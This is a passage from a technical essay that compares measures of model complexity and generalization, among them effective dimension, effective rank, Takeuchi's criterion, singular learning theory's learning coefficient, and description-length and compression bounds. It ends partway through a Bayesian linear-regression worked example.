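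Parity is simple to describe but complex for a kernel, because it is an extreme case of poor alignment. The parity function takes *d* inputs, each +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or an odd number of them are +1. Simon and colleagues show that for odd *d* its learnability is at most *n*/2^(*d*−1) under any kernel that is unaffected by rotating the inputs, including the tangent kernel of a fully connected network. With 21 inputs and 50,000 examples, the error is at least 0.91, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

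Alignment explains errors better than it predicts them, because calculating it exactly requires the target's coefficients over the whole data distribution. Simon and colleagues call the formula that contains these coefficients the "omniscient risk estimator". A complexity measure, by contrast, has to be computable without held-out data.

### Effective dimension as a count of parameters

The sum of the learnabilities, 1.5 in the example, is the effective dimension of kernel ridge regression. For any single training set, the sum is exactly the trace of the matrix *S* that turns the *n* training labels into the *n* fitted values. Statisticians have long used this trace as an effective number of parameters because it equals the number of coefficients in ordinary linear regression with fewer coefficients than examples.

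If the training inputs are reused with fresh labels, the expected generalization gap is 2σ²·tr(*S*)/*n* for any target. Alignment therefore affects the gap only when the test inputs are new. The three-mode example has no noise, so its same-input gap would be zero, and the gaps in the table come entirely from the new inputs.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) defines an effective parameter count that reflects this difference between old and new inputs. It applies to the many methods that predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. The count is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs and multiplied by *n*. A method that averages the labels of the *k* nearest training examples has *k* weights of 1/*k*, so its count is *n*/*k*.

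A linear method that fits any labels exactly predicts each training input's own label, so its effective parameter count at the training inputs equals the number of training examples, *n*, however many features the model has. At new inputs, the count can still fall as features are added. Curth and colleagues repeated the double-descent experiments of Belkin and co-workers on 10,000 handwritten digits, using decision trees, boosted trees and regression on random features. When they plotted test error against the effective count at new inputs instead of the raw parameter count, the double-descent curves became the U-shaped curves found in textbooks.

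One explanation of the second descent in regression is that, once there are more features than the *n* training examples, the method still fits only *n* coefficients, and the extra features improve the *n* directions that it fits. The accompanying count of effective parameters uses unlabelled test inputs as well as the training data, but no test labels.

### Effective ranks, where larger is better

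Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied when a linear model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. Their model has no ridge and uses the solution with the smallest norm. They define two "effective ranks" of the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs' covariance matrix after setting aside the *k* largest:

*rₖ* = (Σ*ᵢ*₍*ᵢ*>*ₖ*₎λ*ᵢ*)/λ*ₖ*₊₁ and *Rₖ* = (Σ*ᵢ*₍*ᵢ*>*ₖ*₎λ*ᵢ*)²/Σ*ᵢ*₍*ᵢ*>*ₖ*₎λ*ᵢ*².

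Both *rₖ* and *Rₖ* equal the number of remaining eigenvalues if these are all the same, and *Rₖ* lies between *rₖ* and *rₖ*². Let *k* be the smallest number for which *rₖ* is at least a constant times *n*. If *k* is a small enough fraction of *n*, the extra test error from fitting the noise is, up to constant factors, σ²(*k*/*n* + *n*/*Rₖ*). Good prediction therefore requires a large effective rank among the small eigenvalues, so that the noise spreads over many directions that hardly affect predictions.

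Spectra that allow benign overfitting are uncommon in infinite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues are fixed and proportional to *k*^(−α)·ln(*k* + 1)^(−β), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the sample size.

Two more spectra, both with *n* = 100 and no ridge, show how far the counts diverge. The first has a single eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, and the second has 200 equal eigenvalues. The values below follow from the learnability formulas, which give *n*(*E*₀ − 1) for Curth and colleagues' count at new inputs.

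| Count | 9, 1 and 1/9, with ridge | One large and 10,000 small | 200 equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of learnabilities | 1.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Curth and colleagues, training inputs | 1.09 | 100 | 100 |
| Curth and colleagues, new inputs | 1.20 | 1.84 | 100 |
| Bartlett and colleagues, *Rₖ* | 1.25 (*k* = 0) | 10,000 (*k* = 1) | 200 (*k* = 0) |
| Overfitting factor *E*₀ | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.00 |

Without a ridge, the learnabilities must sum to *n*, which is 100 in both cases. Yet fitting the noise increases the noise in the test error by only about 2% in one case and doubles it in the other. The better spectrum has a lower count at new inputs and a higher effective rank. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) uses effective ranks to bound *E*₀ from above. Effective rank and effective dimension are easy to mistake for the same quantity because their names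 sound interchangeable.

### The Hessian version

For neural networks, the most common version of effective dimension replaces the kernel's eigenvalues with those of the Hessian. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, take this version from David MacKay's 1992 work and define it as Σλᵢ/(λᵢ + z), where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and z is a positive constant.

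The sum has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with variance 1/*z*. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the data reduce the variance along eigenvector *i* to 1/(λ*ᵢ* + *z*). This is a fractional reduction of λ*ᵢ*/(λ*ᵢ* + *z*), which is that direction's contribution to the sum. In this model, the Hessian and the kernel matrix have the same non-zero eigenvalues up to a common noise factor, so the Hessian version of the sum equals the trace of *S* when *z* matches the ridge.

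Maddox and colleagues relate effective dimension to the norm of the fitted function. If the labels come from the assumed model, the expected squared kernel norm of that function equals the effective dimension. This equality holds only on average over labels. With the inputs and ridge penalty fixed, the norm changes with the labels but the effective dimension of kernel regression does not, so neither quantity determines the other across datasets.

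The choice of *z* can reverse the ranking of two minima by effective dimension. Suppose one minimum has a single Hessian eigenvalue of 100 and another has five eigenvalues of 1, with all other eigenvalues zero. At *z* = 1 their effective dimensions are 0.99 and 2.5, but at *z* = 1,000 they are 0.091 and 0.005. For large *z*, the effective dimension is close to the Hessian trace, a measure of sharpness, divided by *z*. As *z* goes to zero, it approaches the rank, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

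Rescaling affects the effective dimension in the same way. In the two-weight network with *z* = 1, it is 4/5 = 0.8 at (1, 1) and 200.02/201.02 = 0.995 at (10, 0.1), although the function is the same. The difference disappears only in the limit as *z* goes to zero, where both values are 1. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only models with the same parametrization.

The experiments used networks that were trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and reached a training loss below 0.1. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each of three measures and the cross-entropy loss on the test set.

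| Networks | Effective dimension | Path norm | Logarithm of path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks of varying width | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Convolutional networks of varying width and depth | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Residual networks of varying width, 20% of labels corrupted | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Maddox and colleagues conclude that effective dimension is the better guide overall, partly because it has a clearer interpretation. The comparison is hard to interpret because the path norm and its logarithm, in the last two columns, rank all networks identically, yet taking the logarithm raises the correlation from 0.56 to 0.94. Pearson correlation measures how closely a relationship follows a straight line, which explains much of effective dimension's apparent advantage over the path norm. Compared with the logarithm, effective dimension does equally well once and worse twice. The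 estimates of effective dimension also use only about 100 of each network's largest eigenvalues, so none can be much above 100, though Maddox and colleagues expect the omitted eigenvalues to contribute little.

The Hessian version of effective dimension has more trouble with double descent in linear regression. Curth and colleagues point out that without a ridge it equals the rank of the data matrix, which stays at *n* once there are more features than examples and so cannot track the second descent. With a fixed positive *z*, it still cannot fall as the number of features grows, because adding a feature to a linear model never lowers the non-zero eigenvalues. Maddox and colleagues report a linear example in which effective dimension falls along with the test error, but the fall would have to come from some further choice, such as scaling the features down as their number grows.

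### Fisher information and Takeuchi's criterion

Another version uses the Fisher information matrix *F*. This is the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, averaged over examples, with labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. Using the real labels instead gives the gradient covariance *C*. Maddox and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which the Fisher matrix and the tangent kernel behaved much like the Hessian under double descent.

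The Hessian *H* and the Fisher matrix are closely related. For ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, they have the same diagonal entries, and so the same trace, but entries that involve weights in different layers can differ. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore overstate the relation when they say that the two matrices are exactly equal for these networks. The two-weight network shows how the matrices can differ, if we treat its squared loss as the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian model. The mixed entry is 4*w*₁*w*₂ − 2 in the Hessian and 2*w*₁*w*₂ in the Fisher matrix, and these are equal only where *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, at zero loss.

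Takeuchi's information criterion (1976) estimates the expected gap between test and training loss from *H*, the Hessian of the expected loss, and *C*, the covariance of the per-example gradients. For large samples, and with the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the gap is tr(*H*⁻¹*C*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. If the model can represent the true distribution of the data, *C* equals *H* and the trace is the number of weights. Otherwise the trace acts as an effective number of parameters, in which a flat direction with noisy gradients can count for more than 1.

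The classical derivation requires a single best setting of the weights and an invertible Hessian. Rescaling symmetry violates both conditions, as the curve of minima in the two-weight network shows. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the conditions effectively hold near the kernel regime, where training converges to a unique solution close to the starting weights. The paper revises a 2022 manuscript, so its networks are small by current standards.

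They trained over 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four image datasets. Within each of 15 combinations of architecture and dataset, they compared the estimated trace with the gap in loss. They used the number of weights per training example as a proxy for closeness to the kernel regime. The correlation was high where this ratio was large, including for a network with about 3,400 weights per example. The trace of *H*, *F* or *C* alone did not correlate with the gap.

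The small networks complicate the claim that the correlation disappears outside the kernel regime. Among three-layer networks with only 0.02 weights per example, the correlation was high for linear networks and for non-linear ones with shortcut connections, but negative for non-linear ones without shortcuts. This ratio was the same in all of them, so it cannot explain the difference. Naganuma and colleagues say that a high ratio is not enough for the kernel regime, because the tangent kernel must also stay nearly constant during training, but they did not measure whether it did. They also left out batch normalization and data augmentation, two standard techniques that can move training away from that regime.

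The estimates have a more basic problem. An exact calculation for even a small residual network would take over 200 terabytes of memory, so for larger networks Naganuma and colleagues used only the diagonals of the matrices, or the still simpler ratio tr(*C*)/tr(*H*). They also calculated the trace on validation data, so it is not strictly a complexity measure. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) explain in *Flatness After All?* that the ratio essentially compares a network's actual mistakes with its average uncertainty. It tends to zero on the training data of an overfitted network, and becomes very large on new data if the network is confident when it is wrong. Such mistakes also raise the test loss, so part of the reported correlation may come from the validation data and not from any count of parameters.

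Shoham and colleagues derive a condition under which the Hessian version of effective dimension is the correct measure. They call this version the soft rank and set *z* to the strength of the weight decay. The condition is that the network is calibrated at the minimum and that its mistakes and uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. A network is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out as predicted. Under this condition, *H*, *F* and *C* coincide over the data distribution, and the expected gap in loss for large *n* is the soft rank divided by *n*. A soft rank of 500 with 50,000 examples would mean a gap of 0.01.

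Overfitted networks are usually not calibrated, and Shoham and colleagues argue that one must then multiply the soft rank by tr(*C*)/tr(*H*). Two networks with the same effective dimension can therefore have different generalization gaps if one is more confident in its mistakes. Shoham and colleagues consider the soft rank fairly easy to estimate from training data, but the ratio essentially impossible to estimate that way.

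## The learning coefficient and description length

The Hessian version of effective dimension ignores directions in which the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero, but the loss can still rise in those directions, as *w*⁴ does on both sides of *w* = 0. The learning coefficient accounts for them because it depends on the volume of weight settings with nearly minimal loss, not on second derivatives. A solution with a larger volume takes fewer bits to specify, so the learning coefficient is closely tied to some but not all kinds of description length.

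### The volume law

Take a minimum of the expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. The statistician Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed that as ε goes to zero

*V*(ε) ~ *c*·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(*m*−1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient, *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, and *c* is a constant. The law requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Watanabe applied the law to the whole space of weights, while *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a small ball around one minimum, which gives each solution its own λ. When *m* = 1, halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve the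 error.

For example, the loss *w*² is at most ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For *w*⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For *w*₁²*w*₂² the region is |*w*₁*w*₂| ≤ √ε, a cross whose arms lie along the two axes and narrow away from the origin. Its area within the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2. The table gives the share of the interval or square where the loss is at most ε.

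| Loss | λ | *m* | Share at ε = 0.0001 | Share at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| *w*⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

For a product of even powers, the exponents determine λ. Each factor *w*^(2*k*) contributes 1/(2*k*), λ is the smallest of these numbers, and *m* is how many factors share it. Other losses first need a change of coordinates that turns them into products, and Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that one exists. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², one can set *w*₁ = *u*₁ and *w*₂ = *u*₁*u*₂. The loss becomes *u*₁²(1 + *u*₂²), and the factor 1 + *u*₂² doesn't matter because it is never zero. The change of coordinates also multiplies areas by |*u*₁|. A factor |*u*|^*h* in the area raises the number for that coordinate to (*h* + 1)/(2*k*), which here is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

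### Why the learning coefficient is not sharpness

Neither the Hessian of the loss nor λ determines the other. The loss *aw*² has a second derivative of 2*a*, so its sharpness grows with *a*. The interval where the loss is at most ε has length 2√(ε/*a*), so *a* changes the constant *c*, but λ is 1/2 for every *a*. Conversely, the losses *w*₁²*w*₂² and *w*₁⁴*w*₂⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

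They are related, however. If the Hessian at a minimum has *r* non-zero eigenvalues, then λ is *r*/2 plus a contribution from the remaining directions, which is zero when the minima form a smooth valley and the loss is constant along it. In that case 2λ equals *r*, which is also the limit of the Hessian effective dimension as its constant *z* goes to zero.

A model is *regular* if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. In a regular model with *d* weights, the settings near a minimum with loss at most ε form an ellipsoid. The length of each of its *d* axes is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(*d*/2). This means λ is *d*/2 at every minimum and can't be used to tell minima apart.

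Neural networks are *singular* because some changes to the weights do not change the predictions. The low-loss region is therefore larger than an ellipsoid, and λ is usually below *d*/2. For the two-weight network *w*₁*w*₂*x*, *d*/2 = 1, but λ = 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Lau and colleagues also used a formula that Aoyagi published in 2024 to calculate λ for randomly drawn deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no non-linear units. λ tended to fall as the networks became deeper, even though the number of weights rose.

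The agreement between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) follows from a general invariance. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which alters *c* but not the exponent. The volume *V*(ε) at a fixed ε is not invariant. The invariance of λ answers most of the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against flatness, but it requires the inverse to be smooth. If the weight *w* is written as *u*³, the model expresses the same functions, but the loss *w*² becomes *u*⁶ and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6, because the inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero.

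### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure *V*(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the average loss near the trained weights. If *K* is the excess loss and weights are drawn with a probability density proportional to exp(−*tK*), the average of *tK* approaches λ as *t* grows. For example, if *K* = *aw*², the density is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2*at*), and the average of *tK* is exactly 1/2. If *K* = *w*⁴, the average of *tK* is exactly 1/4.

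The procedure for a network trained on *n* examples, with trained weights *ŵ*, is as follows.

1. Calculate the training loss at *ŵ*.
2. Set *t* = *n*/log *n*, which is about 4,600 for 50,000 examples. Watanabe showed in 2013 that this choice gives the correct leading terms for large *n*.
3. Add a penalty (γ/2)‖*w* − *ŵ*‖², which keeps the samples near *ŵ*.
4. Start at *ŵ* and take many small steps. Each step moves the weights by η/2 times the downhill gradient of *t* times the loss on a small batch of examples plus the penalty, and then adds normal noise of variance η.
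5. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, subtract the loss at *ŵ* and multiply by *t*.

For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 2,048 images and usually 3,000 steps, keeping only the last tenth. Unlike λ itself, the estimator uses the training loss, so it needs no held-out data.

With these finite settings, the estimate is closer to effective dimension than the definition of λ suggests. Where the loss is quadratic with Hessian eigenvalues *hᵢ*, perfect sampling gives ½Σ*hᵢ*/(*hᵢ* + γ/*t*), which is half the effective dimension with *z* = γ/*t*. As *t* grows, the estimate tends to half the number of non-zero eigenvalues, but at any finite *t* it depends on curvature. It also changes under rescaling, because the penalty applies equally to all weights.

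The best evidence for the estimator's accuracy comes from deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true value. In experiments with about 1,000 to 100 million weights, the estimates followed the theoretical values closely, even when the networks had to be trained first. The formula gives the smallest λ among all global minima, but the experiments used randomly chosen minima, whose λ could in principle differ.

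The step size η matters most in practice. If it is too small, the sampler does not move far enough and the estimate is too low; if it is too large, the estimate is too high or the weights diverge. Lau and colleagues check the step size with an acceptance probability, borrowed from an exact sampling method, that should be between 0.9 and 0.95. Their advice to increase the step size when the probability is too low appears to be reversed. Estimates can be negative if the sampler reaches weights with a lower loss than *ŵ*. Lau and colleagues removed such cases by hand from the residual-network experiments. A large γ avoids this problem but makes the estimate less sensitive to the shape of the loss.

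Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, list more basic weaknesses. The theorems that justify this kind of sampling assume long runs and shrinking steps, and some of their conditions fail for neural networks. The estimates also vary with *t*, although in theory they shouldn't. For the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, the theoretically motivated *t* gave unstable results, so the team set *t* = 30 and γ = 300. These settings imply *z* = 10 in the formula for a quadratic loss, so a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 contributes about 0.045 instead of 0.5. The team took only 100 to 200 steps per run, compared with at least 10,000 for the linear networks. The estimates were in the hundreds, which the team considers unrealistic for models of this size, so it recommends comparing checkpoints of one model under fixed settings.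 One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre processor.

### Two-part codes and the precision of weights

A probability distribution *p* defines a code in which an outcome *x* takes about −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model, which is a distribution, and then the data encoded with it. The total length is the length of the model plus the sum of −log *p*(*xᵢ*) over the *n* examples, which is *n* times the training loss when the loss is the average negative log-likelihood. A more detailed model takes more bits to transmit but shortens the encoded data.

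The sender has to round the weights. In a regular model, an error of *s* in one weight raises the loss in proportion to *s*², and so lengthens the data part in proportion to *ns*². Rounding to steps of about 1/√*n* keeps this increase bounded. Each weight then takes ½ log *n* nats plus a constant, and *d* weights take (*d*/2)·log *n*. Finer rounding would lengthen the model part without shortening the data part by more than a constant.

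Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this idea in 1997 to argue for flat minima, because a flat minimum allows coarser rounding. For a quadratic loss, quadrupling the curvature in one direction halves the largest acceptable rounding error, which adds one bit. Summed over all directions, curvature adds ½ log det *H* to the description length, where det *H* is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Lau and colleagues note that this term is ill-defined for neural networks, because a single zero eigenvalue makes it minus infinity.

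Sharpness and λ thus affect different terms of the description length. If one minimum has a million times the curvature of another in a single direction, its description is about 10 bits longer, however many examples there are. An increase of 1/2 in λ adds ½ log₂ *n* bits, which is also about 10 bits for a million examples but keeps growing with *n*. With enough examples, a difference in λ therefore outweighs any fixed difference in curvature, though curvature can matter more for small datasets.

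The code must describe both the model and the data, so the best solution can change with dataset size. Suppose one minimum has λ = 10 and another has λ = 100 but a loss lower by 0.01 per example. Ignoring smaller terms, the solution with λ = 10 gives the shorter total code length up to about 104,000 examples. Beyond that, the saving of 0.01 per example outweighs the extra 90·log *n* nats for the model.

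### The singular theorem

The rounding argument assumes that every weight needs the same precision. Urdshals and colleagues replace it with a code for singular models and prove that its length in excess of an ideal code is

λ·log *n* − (*m* − 1)·log log *n* + a bounded term.

The ideal code uses the distribution *q* that generated the data, and λ and *m* come from the volume law around *q*. In the proof, the distance between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra nats per example needed to encode data from one distribution with the code for another.

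First, the sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within ε of a grid point. They give each grid point a code of length log(total volume of weights/*V*), where *V* is the volume of weight settings whose distributions lie within ε of that point. A distribution that many weight settings can produce therefore has a short code. This step treats overlapping regions of weight settings as nearly separate, and Urdshals and colleagues only outline a justification for this.

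The sender then finds the distribution that fits the data best, transmits the nearest grid point, and encodes the data with it. If ε is proportional to 1/*n*, the grid point is within about 1/*n* of the truth, so the data part exceeds its ideal length by a bounded amount over all *n* examples. A much finer grid would lengthen the model part without shortening the data part by as much. A grid coarser by a factor *g* would shorten the model part by only about λ·log *g*, but could lengthen the data part by an amount proportional to *g*.

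The remaining step is to calculate the length of the first part. The relevant volume is centred on the chosen grid point instead of on *q*, but Urdshals and colleagues show that it lies between two volumes centred on *q* whose tolerances differ only by constant factors. Substituting 1/*n* for ε in the volume law then gives −log *V* = λ·log *n* − (*m* − 1)·log log *n*, up to a bounded term.

The theorem requires that the model can represent *q* exactly, that the examples are independent, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that every outcome has a probability above some fixed positive number. The loss must also be analytic, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks because max(*z*, 0) has a corner. Urdshals and colleagues say they assume finitely many outcomes only for convenience. They regard the independence assumption as a severe weakness for language, and suggest treating each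 stretch of text that fills the model's context window as one example.

The theorem also does not imply that ordinary file compression reaches this length. Urdshals and colleagues offer a less formal argument for quantization, which rounds all weights to a common grid. They match the volume of a grid cell to *V*(ε) and conclude that each of the *d* weights needs about (λ/*d*)·log₂(1/ε) bits. But a cell with this volume may not fit inside the low-loss region. Consider a model with two weights and loss *w*₁², in which *w*₂ has no effect. Since λ = 1/2, the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. A common grid needs twice as many, because *w*₁ must be accurate to about √ε and the grid uses the same number of bits for *w*₂. The nearly linear relation they report between estimated λ and quantization in Pythia is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

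### Prequential codes

In a prequential code, the sender and receiver train the same model on the examples already sent and use its predictions to encode each new one, so the sender doesn't need to send the weights. The total length is the sum of the losses on examples the model had not yet seen, so a model that learns quickly gives a short code even if it has billions of weights.

Coin tosses are a simple example. Suppose that after *k* heads in *j* tosses, both parties predict heads on the next toss with probability (*k* + 1)/(*j* + 2). Bayes' theorem gives this rule if every bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand. Encoding a thousand tosses with 500 heads then takes 1,004.7 bits, compared with 1,000 under the true distribution of a fair coin. The excess of 4.7 bits is close to ½ log₂ 1,000 ≈ 5.0, as expected for one parameter and λ = 1/2.

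If a Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability, its prequential length is exactly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the whole dataset in advance. Watanabe proved that this quantity also grows as *n* times the minimal training loss plus λ·log *n*. So λ determines the leading excess of both the Bayesian prequential code and the singular two-part code. The excess for one further example is λ·log(*n* + 1) − λ·log *n*, or about λ/*n*, which is how far the expected test loss exceeds its minimum.

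In Watanabe's theory, the expected generalization gap, or test loss minus training loss, is about 2ν/*n*, where ν is the singular fluctuation, a separate quantity from the learning coefficient λ. In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν both equal *d*/2, so the gap is *d*/*n*, in agreement with Takeuchi's criterion. In singular models λ and ν can differ, so λ alone does not determine the gap, even for an ideal Bayesian learner.

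Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used prequential codes for networks trained in the usual way on image labels. These codes were much shorter than ones that transmitted the networks' weights with variational methods, a standard Bayesian approximation. The theorem about λ does not cover such prequential codes, because their length depends on what an ordinary training algorithm learns from each part of the data. Two algorithms that end at the same weights end at the same λ, but their prequential code lengths can differ if one learned faster.

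### Kolmogorov complexity and Skalse's criticism

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in a fixed general-purpose programming language. It doesn't depend on a neural network architecture, and changing the language changes it by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter. If the complexities of two functions differ by 500 bits in one language, switching to a language that needs a 1,000-bit interpreter could still reverse their order. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

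The learning coefficient depends on the architecture much more strongly. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight *w* between 0 and 1 and computes *w*⁸*f*₁ + (1 − *w*⁸)*f*₂. Let *f*₁ be the identity function and *f*₂ a random lookup table whose shortest program is very long. Near *w* = 1 the squared error is proportional to (1 − *w*)², so *f*₁ has λ = 1/2. Near *w* = 0 it is proportional to *w*¹⁶, so *f*₂ has λ = 1/16, and this lower value makes the random table the simpler solution for this model.

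Lau and colleagues wrote this partly in response to Skalse (2023), who in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that the theory explains generalization in neural networks. Skalse gives a similar example, a 15-parameter model that fits polynomials and favours an intuitively less plausible one. It satisfies the theory's assumptions but would generalize badly from small datasets. Skalse therefore calls the theory's generalization result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good performance only relative to the model's inductive bias. An explanation of why networks do well on real problems must also show that this bias suits those problems. Skalse adds that the result concerns the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees success for any classifier with finite VC dimension that minimizes its training error.

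In the discussion below Skalse's essay, a researcher who works on the theory thought it came close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalize at all. He agreed that it was still an open question why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, and Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism. The researcher still saw progress, since the theory reduces the open question to why λ and the singular fluctuation are small for natural data.

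Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected to Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts away from how weights determine functions. He pointed out that λ depends on that relation as well as on the data distribution and the prior, and that the asymptotic error λ/*n* is a real result about Bayesian generalization. He suggested that deep-learning researchers were interested in something else, such as finite datasets and ordinary training. But Skalse's example also works because λ depends on the relation between weights and functions. The theorem takes that relation as given and cannot establish that neural networks have a good one.

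Another commenter gave a reason to expect neural networks to differ from the polynomial example. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and the model has four. The spare unit can duplicate another or do nothing, and both possibilities add directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. λ is therefore lower for a target that a smaller network can produce than for one that requires all four units. The commenter acknowledged that this helps only if small networks describe the world well. Skalse agrees that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an additional assumption and not a consequence of the theory. Lau and colleagues also concede that it would be tautological to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for low λ.

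Another difficulty is that the theory relies on the limit of infinite data. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that, with many weights and finite data, the error in the theory's approximation may be exponentially large in the number of weights. The approximation also requires exact singularities. For the loss *w*⁴ + 0.001*w*², λ is 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But the volume shrinks almost as it does for *w*⁴, with an exponent of 1/4, until ε falls to about one millionth. A learner that can resolve differences in loss of about 1/*n* would need around a million examples before the true λ became relevant. The researcher who replied to Skalse considers it an empirical question whether the limit is useful, and reports that the approximation worked well on small datasets in a toy model. An exponent measured at realistic tolerances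 may be more informative than the limit.

### Bounds from compressed weights

A description length can also give a guarantee about one particular trained network. Before anyone looks at the training data, fix a code for networks in which no codeword is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(*B* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)],

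where *B* is the length of that network's codeword in bits. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the training error of a single fixed network is likely to fall below its test error. It allows each network a failure probability of δ/2^*B*. In a code of this kind, the values of 2^(−*B*) sum to at most 1, so the probability of any failure at all is at most δ.

The Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 weights. With *n* = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, storing each weight in 32 bits gives a useless limit of 1,913 percentage points on the gap. A codeword of 10,000 bits would reduce the limit to 26 points. For the limit to match the actual gap of 14.3 points on true labels, the codeword would have to be shorter than about 3,000 bits, or roughly one bit for every 560 weights.

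Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtain short codewords by restricting what training can change. They write the weights as a random starting point plus a fixed random matrix times a much shorter vector, and they train only that vector. A random seed generates the starting point and the matrix, so the sender has to transmit only the vector. To shorten the message further, they round the vector's entries to a few values and give the common values shorter codes. Later work by the same group extended such bounds to language models. The usual loss for language models has no upper limit, so the method mixes each prediction with a uniform distribution to create one.

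The codeword length in these bounds is the size of an actual compressed file, and a better compression method can reduce it without changing the network's predictions. The learning coefficient describes how the length of one idealized code grows with *n*. In principle, using that code in the bound with λ = 100 and 50,000 examples would limit the gap in error to about 10 percentage points, ignoring the bounded terms. But calculating the codewords would require the volumes that nobody can measure, and an estimate of λ does not supply the missing constant. Compressed-weight bounds also hold when the model cannot represent the true distribution, while the singular theorem excludes that case.

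## A regression problem in which all six can be calculated

In Bayesian linear regression, one can calculate all six measures exactly and relate each to a single description length. Consider a model that predicts *w*·*x* from four features, where the labels contain normal noise of variance 1. Each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and precision (one divided by the variance) *A* = 25, so the prior standard deviation is 0.2. The features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The target is half the first feature, so the true weights are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the features have exactly these variances in the training inputs, and the training noise has a mean square of exactly 1 and no correlation with any feature.

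The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is half the squared error plus a constant. Its Hessian *H* is the covariance matrix of the features, so the eigenvalues *hᵢ* of *H* are the four variances. They are also the eigenvalues of the kernel *x*·*x*′, whose eigenfunctions are the features.

### Deriving the code length

The sender and receiver both know the inputs and the model. The sender encodes the *n* labels *y* using the probability density that the model assigned to them in advance. (Rounding the labels to a fixed number of decimals adds the same length under every model.) In nats, the length is

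(*n*/2)·ln 2π + ½‖*y* − *Xŵ*‖² + (*A*/2)‖*ŵ*‖² + ½Σ ln(1 + *nhᵢ*/*A*),

where the rows of *X* are the training inputs and *ŵ* minimizes the sum of the second and third terms.

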